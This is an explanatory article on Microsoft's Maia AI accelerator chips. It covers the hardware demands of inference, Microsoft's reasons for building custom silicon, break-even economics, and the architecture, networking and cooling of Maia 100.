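# Microsoft's Maia AI chips, from Maia 100 to Maia 200

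## What is Maia, and what does an AI chip have to do?

Maia is Microsoft's family of in-house accelerators, chips for the arithmetic of AI models. Microsoft designs them for its own Azure data centers, where they run services such as the Copilot assistant alongside accelerators that the company buys from Nvidia and AMD. An accelerator that a cloud company designs for itself is a custom chip. Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium are the best-known others. Microsoft has announced three generations of Maia:

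- 15 November 2023: Maia 100. Microsoft presented it at its Ignite conference and was already designing a successor. The "100" suggested the first of a family, Microsoft told the reporters of Axios' *Microsoft debuts its own AI chips*.
- 26 January 2026: Maia 200. The first chips went to a data center region near Des Moines, Iowa. Dighe and Levin (2026), in *Deep dive into the Maia 200 architecture*, describe it as Microsoft's first chip and system specifically for inference, the running of finished models.
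- 12 October 2026: Maia 300. Two Microsoft hardware executives, Borkar and Dighe (2026), in *Deep dive into Azure Maia 300 architecture*, presented the design. Production deployments begin in 2027, according to Peddie (2026), in *Microsoft builds Maia 300 for inference*.

### Multiplying matrices

The hardware handles a language model as an enormous set of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in tables called matrices. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are word fragments. To process one token, the chip turns it into a list of numbers and multiplies that list by one matrix after another, through dozens of layers. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 billion operations per token. Most of these operations don't depend on each other, so a chip can do many of them at once. An ordinary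 processor has a modest number of flexible cores, while an accelerator has big grids of simple units that multiply and add in parallel.

Training sets the model's parameters. The hardware runs the model over a huge body of text, measures the error in each prediction and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. That takes about six operations per parameter per token instead of two. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) uses this rule to estimate that Meta's Llama 3 70B took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. A single accelerator working at a steady five petaFLOPS (five thousand trillion operations per second) would need 40 years for that, so companies spread training over thousands of chips.

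Inference uses the model's parameters, without changing them, to answer requests. Each answer takes far less computation than a training run, but someone is usually waiting for it, and requests continue for as long as the service runs.

### Prefill and decode

Inference has two phases, which strain different parts of the hardware. The first, prefill, processes the prompt. All the prompt's tokens are known from the start, so the chip can fetch a piece of a matrix from memory once and apply it to thousands of tokens, which keeps the arithmetic units busy.

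During decode, the model generates the reply one token at a time. Each token depends on the one before it, so the chip cannot work on both at once. There are also far too many parameters to keep on the processor itself, so the chip has to read them all from memory again for every new token, and it uses each one only briefly. In models that activate only some of their parameters per token, the chip reads only that part.

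A rough calculation shows how much longer a chip can spend reading memory than doing arithmetic. A 70-billion-parameter model at one byte per parameter takes up 70 gigabytes. Suppose it runs on a chip with 7 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth and a peak of 5 petaFLOPS, which are about the figures in Microsoft's *Maia 200*, the announcement of the second chip. For each token, reading the parameters takes 10 milliseconds, and the 140 billion operations take 0.03 milliseconds. With a single conversation to serve, the arithmetic units would sit idle more than 99% of the time, and the reply could not come faster than 100 tokens per second. Doubling the memory speed could double the output, but doubling the petaFLOPS would make almost no difference.

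Operators get around part of the problem by batching, that is, by decoding many users' replies together, so that one reading of the parameters serves all of them. How far this can go follows from a standard formula, the roofline model:

$$\text{achievable throughput} = \min(P_{\text{peak}},\; B \times I)$$

Here *P* is the chip's peak arithmetic rate, *B* is its memory bandwidth (the data it can read per second) and *I* is the number of operations the work performs per byte read. On the chip in the example, the arithmetic and bandwidth limits meet at about 700 operations per byte. One conversation performs two operations per byte, so it would take a batch of around 360 conversations to keep the arithmetic units fully busy.

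In practice, another demand on memory limits batching first. In each layer, the model computes two lists of numbers for every token, called keys and values, which all later tokens refer back to. To avoid recomputing them, the chip stores them in the KV cache, which grows with the conversation. For Llama 3 70B with 16-bit numbers, Patel and Singh calculate a cache of 1.3 gigabytes at about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 gigabytes at 128,000. Batching doesn't help because every user needs a separate cache, as imec's *What is your GPU waiting for?* explains. At 4,000 tokens each, the 360 conversations in the example would need more than 450 gigabytes for their caches alone, while Maia 200 has 216 gigabytes of main memory. Newer model designs and smaller number formats shrink the cache a good deal, but users keep asking for longer contexts.

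Research on real models and simulated chips agrees with the arithmetic. *FengHuang* (2025) estimates that Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, needs roughly 100 times more data per operation in decode than in prefill. *SPAD* (2025) simulated many designs for a decode-only chip and found that larger arithmetic units brought very little benefit. Some operators now run the two phases on separate servers, each with hardware matched to its phase's work.

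### Memory, number formats and links

An accelerator's main memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies beside the processor in the same package, with a thousand or more connections per stack. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) lists a top speed of about 1.25 terabytes per second for one stack of HBM3E, the generation in Maia 200, and about 2 terabytes per second for its successor, HBM4. HBM is hard to make, and taller stacks are harder. Its price per gigabyte rose by 35% between 2023 and 2025, while ordinary memory mostly got cheaper.

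SRAM is the small, very fast memory on the processor die. Using data already stored there takes little time or energy, whereas fetching data from memory outside the chip can take several hundred times the energy of the calculation that uses it. But SRAM takes up a lot of silicon. Maia 200 has 272 megabytes of it, about one eight-hundredth of its HBM, so it can hold the data in use at the moment but not a whole large model. Two chip companies, Cerebras and Groq, tried to do without HBM by filling very large chips with SRAM. According to Ma and Patterson, language models soon outgrew the SRAM, and both companies had to add external memory.

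Another way to reduce the load is to write each number in fewer bits. BF16 uses 16 bits, FP8 uses 8 and FP4 uses 4, so the same 70-billion-parameter model takes 140, 70 or 35 gigabytes. The arithmetic is also faster. Dighe and Levin report that Maia 200 has twice the throughput in FP4 that it has in FP8, and eight times what it has in BF16. But fewer bits mean less precision, and four bits can distinguish only 16 values. Rounding the parameters this coarsely does surprisingly little harm. The intermediate results are harder to round, since a few of them can be about a hundred times larger than the rest, and a scale coarse enough for the large ones rounds the small ones to zero. One remedy is to give each small block of numbers its own scale. Microsoft worked with AMD, Arm, Intel, Meta, Nvidia and Qualcomm on a shared standard for doing this, called MX, which Borkar says Maia 100 was the first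 chip to implement.

The largest models don't fit on one accelerator in any format. Engineers split the matrices across several chips, each chip computes its share, and the chips exchange partial results in layer after layer, for every token. The links that carry this traffic form the scale-up network, which joins up to 6,144 accelerators in Maia 200. In decode, the messages tend to be small and very frequent. Ma and Patterson argue that delay on these links therefore matters more than how much data they can carry, while the opposite is usually true in training.

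### Peak petaFLOPS and performance per dollar

Chip makers like to advertise peak petaFLOPS, which is the number of arithmetic units multiplied by the operations each can perform per clock cycle and by the clock speed. Reaching that peak requires every unit to have data to work on in every cycle, which is far from the usual case, as the decode example shows. Microsoft acknowledges in its announcement that "FLOPS aren't the only ingredient for faster AI". The figure also means little without the number format. Maia 200's peak is 10 petaFLOPS in FP4, 5 in FP8 and, by Dighe and Levin's ratio, about 1.3 in BF16.

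Memory bandwidth is a better guide to decode speed, but its published figure is also a peak. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) timed decode on four Nvidia GPUs (graphics processors) with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The L4, a small card, reached about 81% of its peak bandwidth, while the larger H100 reached 27%. The H100's peak bandwidth is eleven times the L4's, but the bandwidth it achieved was only about four times as high. The tests ran one request at a time, as a robot might, and a cloud service with large batches may well make better use of the H100. Still, specification sheets are a poor basis for predicting which of two chips will produce more tokens, or by how much.

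A cloud company wants to know a chip's performance per dollar, which is its useful output, usually tokens, divided by the full cost of owning and running the hardware. That cost includes the purchase price, electricity, cooling, networking and the building, over the years the hardware stays in service. A slower chip can be better on this measure. For example, a chip that produces 20% fewer tokens at half the cost delivers 60% more tokens per dollar. The result depends on the model, the length of the prompts, the speed promised to each user and the price the company pays for its chips, and outsiders rarely know all of these. Microsoft claims 30% better performance per dollar for Maia 200 than for the latest hardware in its fleet, but it did not name that hardware in the announcement or give the token counts and costs behind the ratio.

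When electricity is the scarce resource, companies count tokens per watt instead. Microsoft's main claim for Maia 300 uses this measure, and practitioners have already questioned the claim, according to InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026).

### Who makes what

Nvidia dominates the sale of finished accelerators. It designs GPUs and their software, and sells the GPUs as anything from single modules to complete racks. Its customers include all the major cloud providers, according to *Business*, Nvidia's description of itself in its annual report. NVIDIA (2026) reported data center revenue of $89.0 billion for the three months to 26 July 2026, more than double that of a year earlier. AMD sells competing GPUs, and Microsoft buys from both companies.

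Neither company owns the factories that make its most advanced chips. Both rely mainly on TSMC in Taiwan, a foundry that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. TSMC sells no chips under its own name, to avoid competing with its customers. It had 534 customers in 2025, including Microsoft. TSMC made Maia 100 on its 5-nanometer process and makes Maia 200 on a 3-nanometer process. Microsoft has chosen a newer process, N2P, for the computing dies of Maia 300.

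The HBM comes from three companies: SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. In February 2026, the market research firm TrendForce (2026) expected Nvidia to buy HBM4 from all three, partly because no single supplier could meet the needs of its next GPU, Rubin. Custom chips use the same supply. SK hynix says Google and Amazon's cloud business are among the companies choosing HBM3E for their own chips, and by August TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026) listed Nvidia as the leading buyer of HBM and Google as the fastest-growing. Patel and Singh cite an International Energy Agency forecast that the HBM shortage, which began in 2025, will last until at least the end of 2027.

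The cloud companies are at the end of this chain. They can buy finished accelerators, design their own or, like Microsoft, do both. A company that designs its own takes over much of the work it would otherwise pay Nvidia for, but it still needs TSMC's production lines and the memory makers' HBM, and it competes with Nvidia for both.

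## Why did Microsoft want its own AI chip?

Until 2016, Microsoft bought most of the hardware in its cloud off the shelf. It then began designing its own servers and racks, which cut costs, and processors eventually became the main part it did not yet design itself. Pat Stemen, a manager in the hardware group, gave this account in Microsoft's launch article for Maia 100. Rani Borkar, who led the group, told The Verge that work toward the custom chips began in 2017, according to *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Unveils the Company’s First In-House A.I. Chip* (2023).

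The company already had some experience with chips. Its Project Catapult used FPGAs, chips that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, for Bing search, networking and AI. Microsoft later hired Intel to make a custom version but had to scrap it because of problems on Intel's side, according to *Microsoft Infrastructure* (Patel and Xie, 2023).

### Athena

Microsoft reportedly began work on the accelerator in 2019, the year it first invested in OpenAI. The Information first reported the project in April 2023, citing two people with direct knowledge of it. The chip was code-named Athena, and a small group of Microsoft and OpenAI employees already had it for testing, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Microsoft Readies AI Chip as Machine Learning Costs Surge*. Microsoft intended Athena for both training language models and inference. It was still debating whether to offer the chip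 to Azure customers, according to DatacenterDynamics' summary of the same report.

In May 2023, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft's chip division had almost 1,000 employees, several hundred of whom worked on Athena. One unnamed source said the company had spent about $2 billion on its chip efforts. The division also worked on chips for servers and Surface computers, so that sum was not for Athena alone, though it is sometimes taken as the project's cost. Bloomberg's sources said AMD was helping with Athena too. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied that AMD was involved, but he used the code name in his denial, which more or less confirmed that the project existed. In October, The Information reported that Microsoft would launch the chip at its Ignite conference the next month, which it did. Patel and Xie identify the chip presented there, Maia 100, as Athena.

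By then Microsoft's rivals were well ahead. Google was already running AI programs on TPUs in its own servers in July 2017, according to Fortune (2017). By April 2023 it had trained PaLM, a large language model, on a supercomputer made of several thousand linked TPUs, according to Gizmodo's *Microsoft Reportedly Pinning its AI Hopes on In-House ‘Athena’ Chip*. Amazon had bought a chip designer, Annapurna Labs, and had two lines of AI chips, Trainium for training and Inferentia for inference. The TPU and Trainium both had paying cloud customers, though DatacenterDynamics noted that many in the industry saw the TPU as the only real rival to Nvidia for developing language models. Meta also had a chip, so Microsoft was the last of the four big American cloud and internet companies to unveil one.

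### The goals Microsoft stated

At the launch, Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud and AI group, said the purpose of designing every layer of the hardware was to "maximize performance, diversify our supply chain and give customers infrastructure choice". Borkar added that Azure hardware should be adjustable for power, performance, sustainability or cost.

Most of the launch article is about how Microsoft designed the parts to work together. A company that designs only the chip has to accept whatever servers, racks and cooling its customers own. Microsoft could change all of them, and for Maia 100 it built a wider rack and a separate liquid-cooling unit that would fit into its existing data centers. It could also test each chip under the conditions it would run in there. Brian Harry, who led the Maia team, said this kind of integration can yield "huge gains in performance and efficiency",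 but the article gives no figure. Stemen pointed out that Microsoft could use the same racks and cooling for accelerators from other companies, so some of the benefit didn't depend on the Maia chip.

AI services can cost ten times as much to deliver as traditional services such as search engines, according to Reuters' *Microsoft introduces its own chips for AI, with eye on cost* (2023). Microsoft planned to run nearly all of its AI products on a common set of models, and Microsoft executives said they had optimized Maia for that work. Borkar also told Reuters that Microsoft would connect the chips with standard Ethernet cabling. The company had used a more expensive Nvidia networking technology in the supercomputers it built for OpenAI.

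Microsoft was careful to present Maia as an additional choice alongside Nvidia's and AMD's chips. At the same event, it announced new Azure services on Nvidia's H100 and AMD's MI300X, and promised to add Nvidia's H200 the following year. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, joined his Microsoft counterpart, Satya Nadella, on stage.

### What reporters and analysts added

Microsoft's launch article mentioned neither Nvidia's prices nor the shortage of its chips, though press coverage focused on them. *Satya Nadella instructed Microsoft to design its own silicon chip* (Hetzner, 2023) described Nadella as unhappy that he might not control the fate of his AI plans. In October, before the launch, The Information's sources had also presented the chip as a way to rely less on Nvidia, according to *Microsoft likely to unveil its first AI chip next month* (Telangana Today, 2023).

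The Information reported that the shortage had forced Microsoft to ration computers among some internal teams. Bloomberg wrote that OpenAI and the new AI services needed more computing power than Microsoft had expected when it ordered chips and set up data centers. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis told The Information that putting language models into Bing, Microsoft 365 and GitHub with off-the-shelf hardware "would cost tens of billions of dollars a year" (SiliconANGLE, *Microsoft reportedly developing its own AI chip named ‘Athena’*, 2023).

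DatacenterDynamics mentioned bargaining power as another possible motive. People in the industry believed that Google and Amazon got better deals from Nvidia because they had their own chips. Microsoft could hope for the same, although outsiders can't check because neither side publishes its prices.

These motives come from unnamed sources and outside analysts, and Microsoft didn't confirm them. Still, they're close to Guthrie's "diversify our supply chain", since most AI chips came from Nvidia in 2023. Headlines about ending Nvidia's hold on the market went too far. The Information's sources said Athena would supplement Microsoft's Nvidia chips, and Ben Bajarin of the analyst firm Creative Strategies told Reuters, "This is not something that's displacing Nvidia."

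### From training and inference to the cost of inference

*Microsoft bets on its own chips to boost Azure, AI workloads* (Foley, 2023) reported that Microsoft offered Maia for both training and inference in November 2023. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a launch statement that the hardware would help in "training more capable models" and make them cheaper for customers.

By January 2026 the aim was much narrower. Microsoft opened its Maia 200 announcement by saying the chip was meant to improve "the economics of AI token generation", and its main commercial claim was the 30% gain in performance per dollar. The chip would support training only indirectly. Microsoft's own model developers were to use it to generate synthetic data and for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training favors the better ones. Both involve a great deal of inference. Microsoft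 still wanted a choice of hardware, and argued for a "portfolio" because a chat assistant has to reply quickly, while cost matters more for bulk summarization.

TechInformed attributed the change to the scale of Microsoft's spending. Microsoft had said it was on track to invest about $80 billion in AI data centers in its 2025 financial year, and at that level the cost of answering requests week after week matters more than the cost of any single training run. Inference is also easier for a newcomer to start with, because a finished model stays fixed while it is in service. Engineers can tune the software for it once and save money on every request, whereas a training run may occupy thousands of chips for weeks while its developers keep changing the model and the code. By October 2026, according to InfoQ, Microsoft was planning to make Maia the primary inference system for its own products.

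### How many chips it takes to break even

Designing an accelerator costs about the same whether the company then makes a thousand or a million. The money goes on engineers' salaries, design software, licensed circuit designs, test chips and the software that runs on the finished product. After that, each chip costs only what the foundry, the memory makers and the assembly firms charge for it. Nvidia's customers pay those costs too, plus a share of Nvidia's design costs and its profit. A custom chip therefore starts with a large loss and recovers a little of it with every unit. It breaks even at

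$$N = \frac{F}{p - c}$$

chips, where *F* is the fixed design cost, *p* is the price of the bought hardware that one custom chip replaces and *c* is the cost of producing one more custom chip.

Microsoft hasn't published any of these numbers, so the example below is an illustration built on press figures from 2023. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft could be secretly working on own AI chip* put the cost of Athena at around $100 million a year, without giving a source. Five years of that, from 2019 to 2023, makes *F* $500 million. For *p*, the example uses $36,000, which is roughly what an Nvidia H100 had cost before sellers on eBay began getting more than $40,000 for one, according to Gizmodo. The saving comes from Dylan Patel's estimate that Athena, "if competitive", could cut the cost per chip by a third compared with Nvidia's, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Building Its Own AI Chip on TSMC's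 5nm Process*. A third of $36,000 is $12,000, which leaves *c* at $24,000. Then:

$$N = \frac{\$500{,}000{,}000}{\$12{,}000} \approx 42{,}000 \text{ chips}$$

Both inputs probably favor the custom chip. A buyer of Microsoft's size surely pays less than that for each GPU, and the design may have cost more. A harsher test would use the $10,000 that Gizmodo gives for the older A100, a third of which is about $3,300, and count the whole $2 billion that Microsoft had reportedly spent on chips of all kinds as the cost of this one.

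| Fixed cost | Break-even if each chip saves $12,000 | Break-even if each chip saves $3,300 |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | about 42,000 chips | about 150,000 chips |
| $2 billion | about 167,000 chips | about 600,000 chips |

Microsoft could most easily lose money by making too few chips. With 10,000 chips, it would save $120 million on hardware after spending $500 million on the design. Including design, each chip would have cost $74,000, about twice the price of the H100 it replaced. IBTimes UK put the saving from Athena at more than $84 million, roughly a third of a year's bill for running ChatGPT at the reported $700,000 a day. That saving wouldn't cover design costs of $100 million a year either. The project made sense only if Microsoft expected its use of AI to grow many times over, toward the tens of billions of dollars a year that Dylan Patel had in mind.

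A delay affects the saving per chip through *p*. Suppose the custom chip arrives a year late, and by then Nvidia sells a product that does 25% more work per dollar. Buying the work of one H100 now costs $28,800 instead of $36,000, so the saving per custom chip falls from $12,000 to $4,800. The extra year of design also raises the fixed cost to $600 million. The break-even volume triples to 125,000 chips, and Microsoft has less time to use them before they are out of date. If Nvidia's improvement is 50%, the saving is zero and no volume is large enough to break even. If the custom chip arrives on time but does 20% less work than planned, the saving per chip also falls to $4,800, before counting the extra servers and electricity it needs.

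The calculation leaves out any bargaining power Maia gives Microsoft with Nvidia. If Nvidia took 5% off an order of 100,000 GPUs at $36,000 each because Microsoft had Maia as an alternative, Microsoft would save $180 million without making any more chips. But a discount also lowers *p*, which reduces the saving from each Maia chip.

The volumes under discussion have since grown. In August 2026, The Next Web's *Microsoft is ordering 300,000+ Maia 300 AI chips from TSMC* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that Microsoft was in talks for more than 300,000 third-generation chips for delivery in 2027. An order of that size would pass the break-even point in three of the table's four cases. But Maia 300 will have different costs, and design costs tend to rise with each new manufacturing process.

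### The case against, and the reply

Even if this arithmetic is right, the program could still fail, because Microsoft controls only some of the numbers in it. Nvidia largely determines *p*, and keeps pushing it down. Between the reported start of Athena in 2019 and the unveiling of Maia 100, Nvidia released the A100 and the H100, and it announced the H200 in the same week as Maia. It has since moved to roughly one new generation a year. By Nvidia's own figures, the H100 could do up to nine times the training work of the A100. A custom chip designed only to match Nvidia's current product will be well behind by the time it reaches the data center. Nvidia can also spread its design costs over the whole market, while Microsoft has only its own data centers. Nadella seemed aware of this after the Maia 200 launch, when he said, according to TechRadar, that "you have to be ahead for all time to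 come" and that Microsoft would keep buying from Nvidia and AMD.

Software widens the gap. Nvidia sells its chips with a programming language, networking equipment and servers, and developers have written most AI software for that package over many years. Microsoft has to write its own tools for Maia and then adapt each model to them. Until it does, the chip is useless for that model, however cheap it is. By contrast, an Nvidia GPU that one team no longer needs can go to almost any other team or Azure customer the next day.

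Models also change faster than chips. If Athena did begin in 2019, its designers started about three years before ChatGPT came out. They had to guess how large models would be when the chip was ready, how much memory a conversation would take up and which number formats would be accurate enough. Developers can change any of these within months, but a mistake in the silicon can't be fixed until the next chip. GPUs are more flexible, so a wrong guess does less harm. Bloomberg's sources said a first version would be only a starting point.

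Microsoft doesn't need a chip that can do everything a GPU does. Nvidia has to satisfy customers who train models, run scientific simulations or write unusual software, and every buyer pays for the parts of the chip that serve the others. If most of Microsoft's AI products run on a few models, its engineers can leave out what those models don't use and devote the silicon and power to what they do use. In Maia 200, they favored 4-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, which suits inference, over the 16-bit arithmetic more common in training. There is also less software work, since a few models handle most of the traffic. The chip doesn't have to match Nvidia's best if it delivers more performance per dollar.

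Google's TPU is good evidence that this can work, but Google also developed PaLM and the Bard assistant that ran on it, so it could design its models and chips to suit each other. Microsoft was in a weaker position in 2023. It controlled the products and the data centers, while the most important models came from OpenAI. OpenAI tested the early chips and gave feedback on the design, and Microsoft could see how the models behaved on its own machines. But Microsoft couldn't decide what the next model would look like, which is the part of the workload a chip designer most needs to know years in advance.

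## What was Maia 100, and how much was it used?

Microsoft launched Maia 100 in November 2023 alongside Cobalt 100, an Arm-based processor for ordinary cloud computing, but gave few technical figures. Most of the detail came in August 2024 at Hot Chips, a conference for chip designers, where two Microsoft engineers presented the design in *Inside Maia 100* (Xu and Ramakrishnan, 2024).

The processor is a single die of about 820 square millimeters, close to the largest that TSMC's machines can print. It has 105 billion transistors, according to Lockwood's *Maia 100*. Four stacks of HBM2E memory, a generation older than the HBM3 on Nvidia's H100, sit beside it in the package. The H100 figures in the table are Nvidia's, for the version used in eight-GPU servers.

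| | Maia 100 | Nvidia H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 105 billion | 80 billion |
| Main memory | 64 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.8 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s |
| On-chip memory | about 500 MB | 50 MB of shared cache, plus smaller memories in each core |
| Peak, BF16 | 0.8 petaFLOPS | 0.99 petaFLOPS |
| Peak, 8 or 9 bits | 1.5 petaFLOPS | 1.98 petaFLOPS |
| Peak, 6 bits | 3 petaFLOPS | no 6-bit arithmetic |
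| Links to other chips, each way | 600 GB/s | 450 GB/s |
| Maximum power | 700 W | 700 W |

Maia 100 is ahead of the H100 or within about 25% of it on most specifications. The exception is memory bandwidth, which is just over half the H100's.

The 9-bit and 6-bit formats belong to the MX family, and their unusual widths presumably include each number's share of its block's common scale. Maia 100 can also store numbers in 4 bits. According to NAND Research's *Microsoft Azure Maia 200*, few other chips used these formats, and Microsoft dropped them in Maia 200 for compatibility.

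### Tiles, clusters and scratchpads

The die contains 64 identical tiles in 16 clusters of four. Each tile has a tensor unit, which multiplies matrices, and a vector processor, which handles the steps between multiplications, such as turning a list of scores into probabilities. The vector processor uses 16-bit or 32-bit numbers because rounding errors matter more in these steps.

A bigger tensor unit has higher peak throughput but wastes more of it on matrices that don't fit. For example, a unit that handles 16 columns at a time needs two passes for a matrix with 20 columns, and leaves 12 of the 32 columns empty. A unit 128 columns wide would leave 108 empty. Xu and Ramakrishnan describe the size of Maia's unit, which measures 16 in two of its three dimensions, as a compromise between peak throughput and waste.

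Each tile has its own SRAM, and the four tiles of a cluster share a second pool. Much of a GPU's on-chip memory is cache, where circuits automatically select which data to keep. Maia 100 uses scratchpads instead, so software controls what goes into the SRAM, where it goes and when to replace it. This suits inference because a finished model performs the same operations in the same order for every token. A compiler can therefore plan the data movements in advance, and the chip needs no circuits to predict them. But a bad plan leaves the arithmetic units idle, with no automatic cache to compensate.

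The chip coordinates these movements with semaphores, which are small hardware signals. To multiply one piece of a matrix, a control processor queues separate commands to fetch the piece from HBM, multiply it and write out the result. It doesn't wait for any of them to finish. The multiplication begins once one semaphore shows that its input has arrived and another that its output has room. When the multiplication ends, it sets the semaphore that allows the write to start. Meanwhile, the copy engine fetches the next piece, so memory transfers and arithmetic overlap.

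### Ethernet inside and outside the server

Microsoft used Ethernet to connect Maia chips both within a server and to other servers, and built twelve 400-gigabit ports into each chip. Nvidia servers of the H100 generation typically use two networks. NVLink, Nvidia's own technology, connects the eight GPUs inside a server, and separate network cards connect the server to others. A Maia server holds four chips. According to Lockwood, each chip uses three ports to connect to each of the other three chips, and its remaining three ports connect to switches. A chip can therefore send 450 gigabytes per second within its server and 150 beyond it. An H100 usually has about 50 gigabytes per second for traffic that leaves the server.

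Diagrams from Azure's chief technology officer, Russinovich, in *Inside Microsoft AI hardware innovation* show eight of these servers, with 32 chips in all, sharing three switches, and each chip is linked to every switch. Russinovich's reasons for choosing Ethernet are mostly commercial: many companies make the equipment, they compete on price, and engineers already have good tools for running it.

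A group of accelerators tolerates lost data and uneven traffic less well than ordinary Ethernet does, since one late message may hold up the whole group. Microsoft therefore wrote its own protocol, similar to an existing one called RoCE, which lets one machine write directly into another's memory. Microsoft's version balances the load better and encrypts the traffic. Xu and Ramakrishnan give figures for bandwidth but not for delay, which matters more for the small, frequent messages sent during decode.

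They also changed how the chips divide up a large multiplication. In a common method, all-reduce, each chip works with its own part of the input and gets a partial sum for every output. The chips then exchange these sums and add them up. Rounding the partial sums too coarsely would make the totals inaccurate, and the next step can't begin until the addition is complete. On Maia 100, each chip instead gathers the whole input from the others and computes its own share of the outputs in full. It can start multiplying before all the input has arrived. It can also apply the next function while the outputs are still in SRAM and round them to a small MX format before sending them on.

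### The rack and its sidekick

A rack's 32 chips use 22 kilowatts when each runs at its maximum of 700 watts, not counting the ordinary processors, switches and fans. Patel and Xie estimate that the whole rack uses about 40 kilowatts, at a time when most older data centers could support around 12 per rack. Microsoft built a wider rack because its usual ones had too little room for the thick power and network cables.

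Almost all of that electricity turns into heat. Air can cool a 700-watt chip, as it does in Nvidia's H100 servers, but this requires tall heat sinks, strong fans and a lot of space. A liter of water absorbs more than 3,000 times as much heat as a liter of air for the same rise in temperature, so liquid-cooled chips can sit much closer together. But the heat still had to leave the building, and Microsoft had not designed its existing data centers for large liquid chillers. Rebuilding them would have been slow and expensive.

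The sidekick is a cabinet beside the rack that works like a car radiator. It pumps cold liquid in a closed loop through metal plates on top of the chips. The liquid picks up heat and returns to the sidekick, where fans transfer the heat to the room's air. The loop also cools the servers' ordinary processors. The sidekick let Microsoft install liquid-cooled chips in a hall with only air conditioning, but the hall still had to supply the power and remove the same amount of heat, and each rack took up extra floor space.

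Microsoft eased the power problem by budgeting only 500 watts per chip, which allows up to 40% more chips on the same supply than a 700-watt budget. This is possible during inference because the arithmetic units spend so much time waiting for memory. According to Russinovich, Microsoft's GPU servers leave 21% of their power budget unused during inference and 3% during training.

### From PyTorch to the chip

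Most AI developers write their models in PyTorch, an open-source programming library. To run one on Maia 100, they load Microsoft's extension and change the target device from "cuda" (Nvidia's software platform) to "maia". Xu and Ramakrishnan demonstrated this with Mistral 7B, a small open model.

That short change relies on a lot of other software. PyTorch breaks the model into operations, and Microsoft's extension matches each one to a kernel, a small program written for the chip. The extension can run the operations one at a time, which makes mistakes easier to find, or compile the whole model first, which is faster. Microsoft supplied kernels for the operations that popular language models use. A developer whose model needs another kernel has to write it.

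Developers can write code for Maia 100 in Triton or with Microsoft's own Maia API. Triton, an open-source language from OpenAI, also works on GPUs, and its compiler manages Maia's scratchpads and semaphores. With the Maia API, the programmer controls every tile and data transfer. FlashAttention, a widely used method for relating each token to the earlier ones, takes hundreds of lines in Triton and thousands in the Maia API. In a 2024 blog post, Microsoft promised that Triton would make programs portable "without sacrificing efficiency". Xu and Ramakrishnan, however, recommend the Maia API for the highest performance, so developers probably had to give up some performance to keep their code portable.

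The presentation also covers a debugger, a profiler and an emulator for testing kernels without the hardware. It gives no measured speed for any model.

### Too little memory bandwidth

Of Maia 100's design choices, the memory aged worst. The chip entered service with less memory bandwidth than a GPU three years older, a version of Nvidia's A100 that used HBM2E to reach 2 terabytes per second in 2020.

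Memory bandwidth limits how fast a Maia server can decode with a model the size of GPT-3. The model's 175 billion parameters take up 175 gigabytes at one byte each, which fits in the 256 gigabytes of memory on one four-chip server. The four chips together read 7.2 terabytes per second, so one pass through the parameters takes 24 milliseconds, and each user can get at most about 41 tokens per second. Four H100s need 13 milliseconds per pass and can reach 77 tokens per second.

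The gap widens when the server handles many users at once. After loading the parameters, the Maia server has 81 gigabytes left for KV caches, and the four H100s have 145, enough for 1.8 times as many conversations of the same length. When the memory is full, each decode step has to read all of it, which takes 36 milliseconds on Maia and 24 on the H100s. The H100s therefore produce about 2.7 times as many tokens in total. This calculation ignores the network and assumes that both chips reach their peak bandwidth, but the result is close to Patel and Xie's estimate at the launch that Maia 100 would have roughly a third of an H100's output on GPT-4 with large batches.

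The small number formats help somewhat, although H100 users can compress their models too. By the same calculation, the Maia server would reach nearly 60% of the H100s' output with 6-bit parameters, provided the model stays accurate enough.

The 500 megabytes of SRAM help much less, although they take up a large part of the die. They would have been very useful for models from a few years earlier. ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition model from 2015, has about 26 million parameters and needs only 51 megabytes in BF16, so the chip could load it once and never read it from HBM again. But the four chips' combined SRAM holds only about 1% of the 175-billion-parameter model, and the rest has to come from HBM for every token.

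Microsoft originally designed Maia 100 for image processing, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's Braga AI chip faces six-month delay, trails Nvidia's Blackwell*, which summarizes a June 2025 article in The Information. The claim comes from unnamed sources and is hard to reconcile with The Information's 2023 report that the chip was for language models, but they may both be right if Microsoft changed the chip's purpose during development. The large SRAM is consistent with an early design for smaller models. The Hot Chips block diagram also includes an image decoder, but this is weak evidence because the H100 has one too. *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Xie, 2025) likewise attributes the chip's lack of bandwidth to a design that predates the generative AI boom.

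ServeTheHome's *Microsoft MAIA 100 AI Accelerator for Azure* (2024) pointed out that using older HBM2E memory kept Microsoft out of the competition with Nvidia and AMD for scarce HBM3. Being able to get the chips may have been worth the loss of speed. Patel and Xie thought that avoiding Nvidia's profit margin would make up for most of the lost speed, but not for slow replies or the extra power and cooling per token. They concluded that Maia 100 could not compete with Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs for chatbots and many of the Copilot tools, which were the services Microsoft had announced it for.

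### Announced and reported use

At the launch, Microsoft said Maia 100 would run some of its largest internal AI workloads. The first chips were due in its data centers in early 2024 and would initially run services such as Copilot and Azure OpenAI, which gives customers access to OpenAI's models. Microsoft was already testing the chip with one of those models, GPT-3.5 Turbo. IT Business also listed Bing, GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT among the intended uses.

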